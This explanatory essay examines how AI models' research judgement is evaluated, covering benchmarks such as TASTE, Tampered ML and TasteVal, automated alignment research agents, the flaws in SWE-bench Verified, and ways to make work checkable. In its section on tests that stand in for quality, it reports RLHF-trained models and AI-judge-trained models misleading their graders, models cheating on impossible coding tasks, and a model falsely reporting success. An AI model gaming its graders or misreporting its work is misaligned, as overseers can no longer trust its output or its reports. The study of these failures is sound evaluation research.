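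To build a test for models, Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that a researcher was strongly confident of after the discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. That left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. With 92 pairs, a model with a true rate of 60% could easily score from 50% to 70%, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

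In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. One of the authors agreed that the gap between 60% and 77% is more fairly described as one between models and pairs of researchers who had conferred. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which isn't long enough to form a considered opinion.

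Fable 5 also did much worse when both proposals answered the same question. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, but the models tended to do it anyway.

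A larger limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the answer key records what experts preferred. A model that judged the proposals more accurately than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using pairs in which the right answer was known in advance. Each pair consisted of an experiment design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one methodological flaw added. Claude Opus 5, which had scored near chance on the safety proposals, picked the sounder design 77.9% of the time. Some of its choices may have been wrongly counted as errors, since a human check suggests that about 14% of the 1,858 pairs are invalid. The models tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional than the sound ones.

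### When something keeps score

AI systems look much stronger when a computer can score their attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again.

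For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference to their results.

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. That difference makes the experiment useful here. The agents didn't need to recognise a good idea in advance. They could try many and use the benchmark to pick the best, which nobody can do with a ten-year plan. The longer paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), accepts that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

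*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently people and models choose experiments on a fixed problem with a score. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So models can already be better than experts at choosing the next experiment when each experiment returns a number, even though they are close to useless at predicting which of two safety proposals experts will prefer.

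### Tests that stand in for quality

Without a formal test, people use a substitute, most often human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge each answer to a reading question or programming problem. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved more of its answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

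Those models are now old, but the effect also occurs with newer models and with AI judges. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues saw it when a model trained to win an AI judge's approval learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Models also still misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

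Training a model on reviewers' approval can make their verdicts less informative even as it improves the work. Suppose a model makes two kinds of error equally often, one that reviewers always notice and one that they never notice. Reviewers catch half of the flawed reports. If training then removes every noticeable error, fewer reports are flawed, but reviewers catch none of the flawed ones that remain. An editor who still assumed that reviewers catch half would put too much trust in a clean review.

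Automatic tests can also be unreliable. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming tasks, each with tests that decide whether a solution works. OpenAI published it in 2024 after paying software developers to screen out unfair tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires a function name that the task never mentioned. A model that has memorised the original solution will use that name and pass, even though correct solutions with other names fail.

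Even a fair benchmark may leave out much of what an employer wants. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results, met the standard it expects of employees.

Without a formal test, research ideas are usually judged by what other researchers do with them. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citation speed may be a poor measure of quality. A weak paper on a fashionable topic can certainly attract citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in 2026. This measure counts a brilliant idea as a miss if nobody else had it.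 To see how much this mattered, experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, and they rated those with no counterpart among the published papers lowest. This is some reassurance about the measure, although the reviewers may share the blind spots of the researchers whose papers set the standard.

### Making part of the work checkable

A checker who can't test the whole of an essay or plan can often arrange to test some of it.

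When no formal test exists, one option is to write tests before producing a solution. Wei describes this as doing some of the research in advance, which is worthwhile when the same tests will be used on many solutions. It also stops the producer from deciding afterwards what counts as success. Chen and colleagues made each agent write up its method before seeing any results, and they kept one benchmark hidden so that agents couldn't tailor their methods to it. But people can only write tests for qualities they have thought of. For example, someone probably won't think to check a screen's height before buying it until they have had a sore neck.

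A checker can also separate the facts from the judgement. Someone planning a café may claim that the rent is £30,000 a year, that 2,000 people walk past each day, that one in 20 will come in, and that the café will therefore make money. The checker can read the lease, count the people walking past, and redo the arithmetic. That leaves the guess that one in 20 will come in, which is much easier to argue about than whether "the plan is sound".

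Checking each statement in an essay doesn't protect against selective facts, because an essay can mislead with only true statements by leaving out the inconvenient ones. If honest and slanted essays get their facts right equally often, then checking 40 facts and finding no errors gives no evidence about slant, though the checker may well feel reassured.

Asking for predictions can provide evidence sooner. Someone with a theory about the next 30 years can usually name something that should happen in the next six months. *rTaste* (2026) tests AI agents this way by having each one read a new paper, propose five cheap experiments and predict their results. But a correct prediction supports a theory over its rivals only if they don't predict the same result.

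Predictions also build a track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best guide to an expert, but the record has to be long to be informative. If a forecaster's "90% likely" events happen only 80% of the time, at least nine out of ten will still happen in 38% of batches of ten, but at least 90 out of 100 will happen in under 1% of batches of 100. A weather forecaster can make 100 forecasts in a few months, but someone who advises governments on thirty-year plans will retire before the first result comes in. Others can check only the adviser's record on shorter-term questions, which may require different skills.
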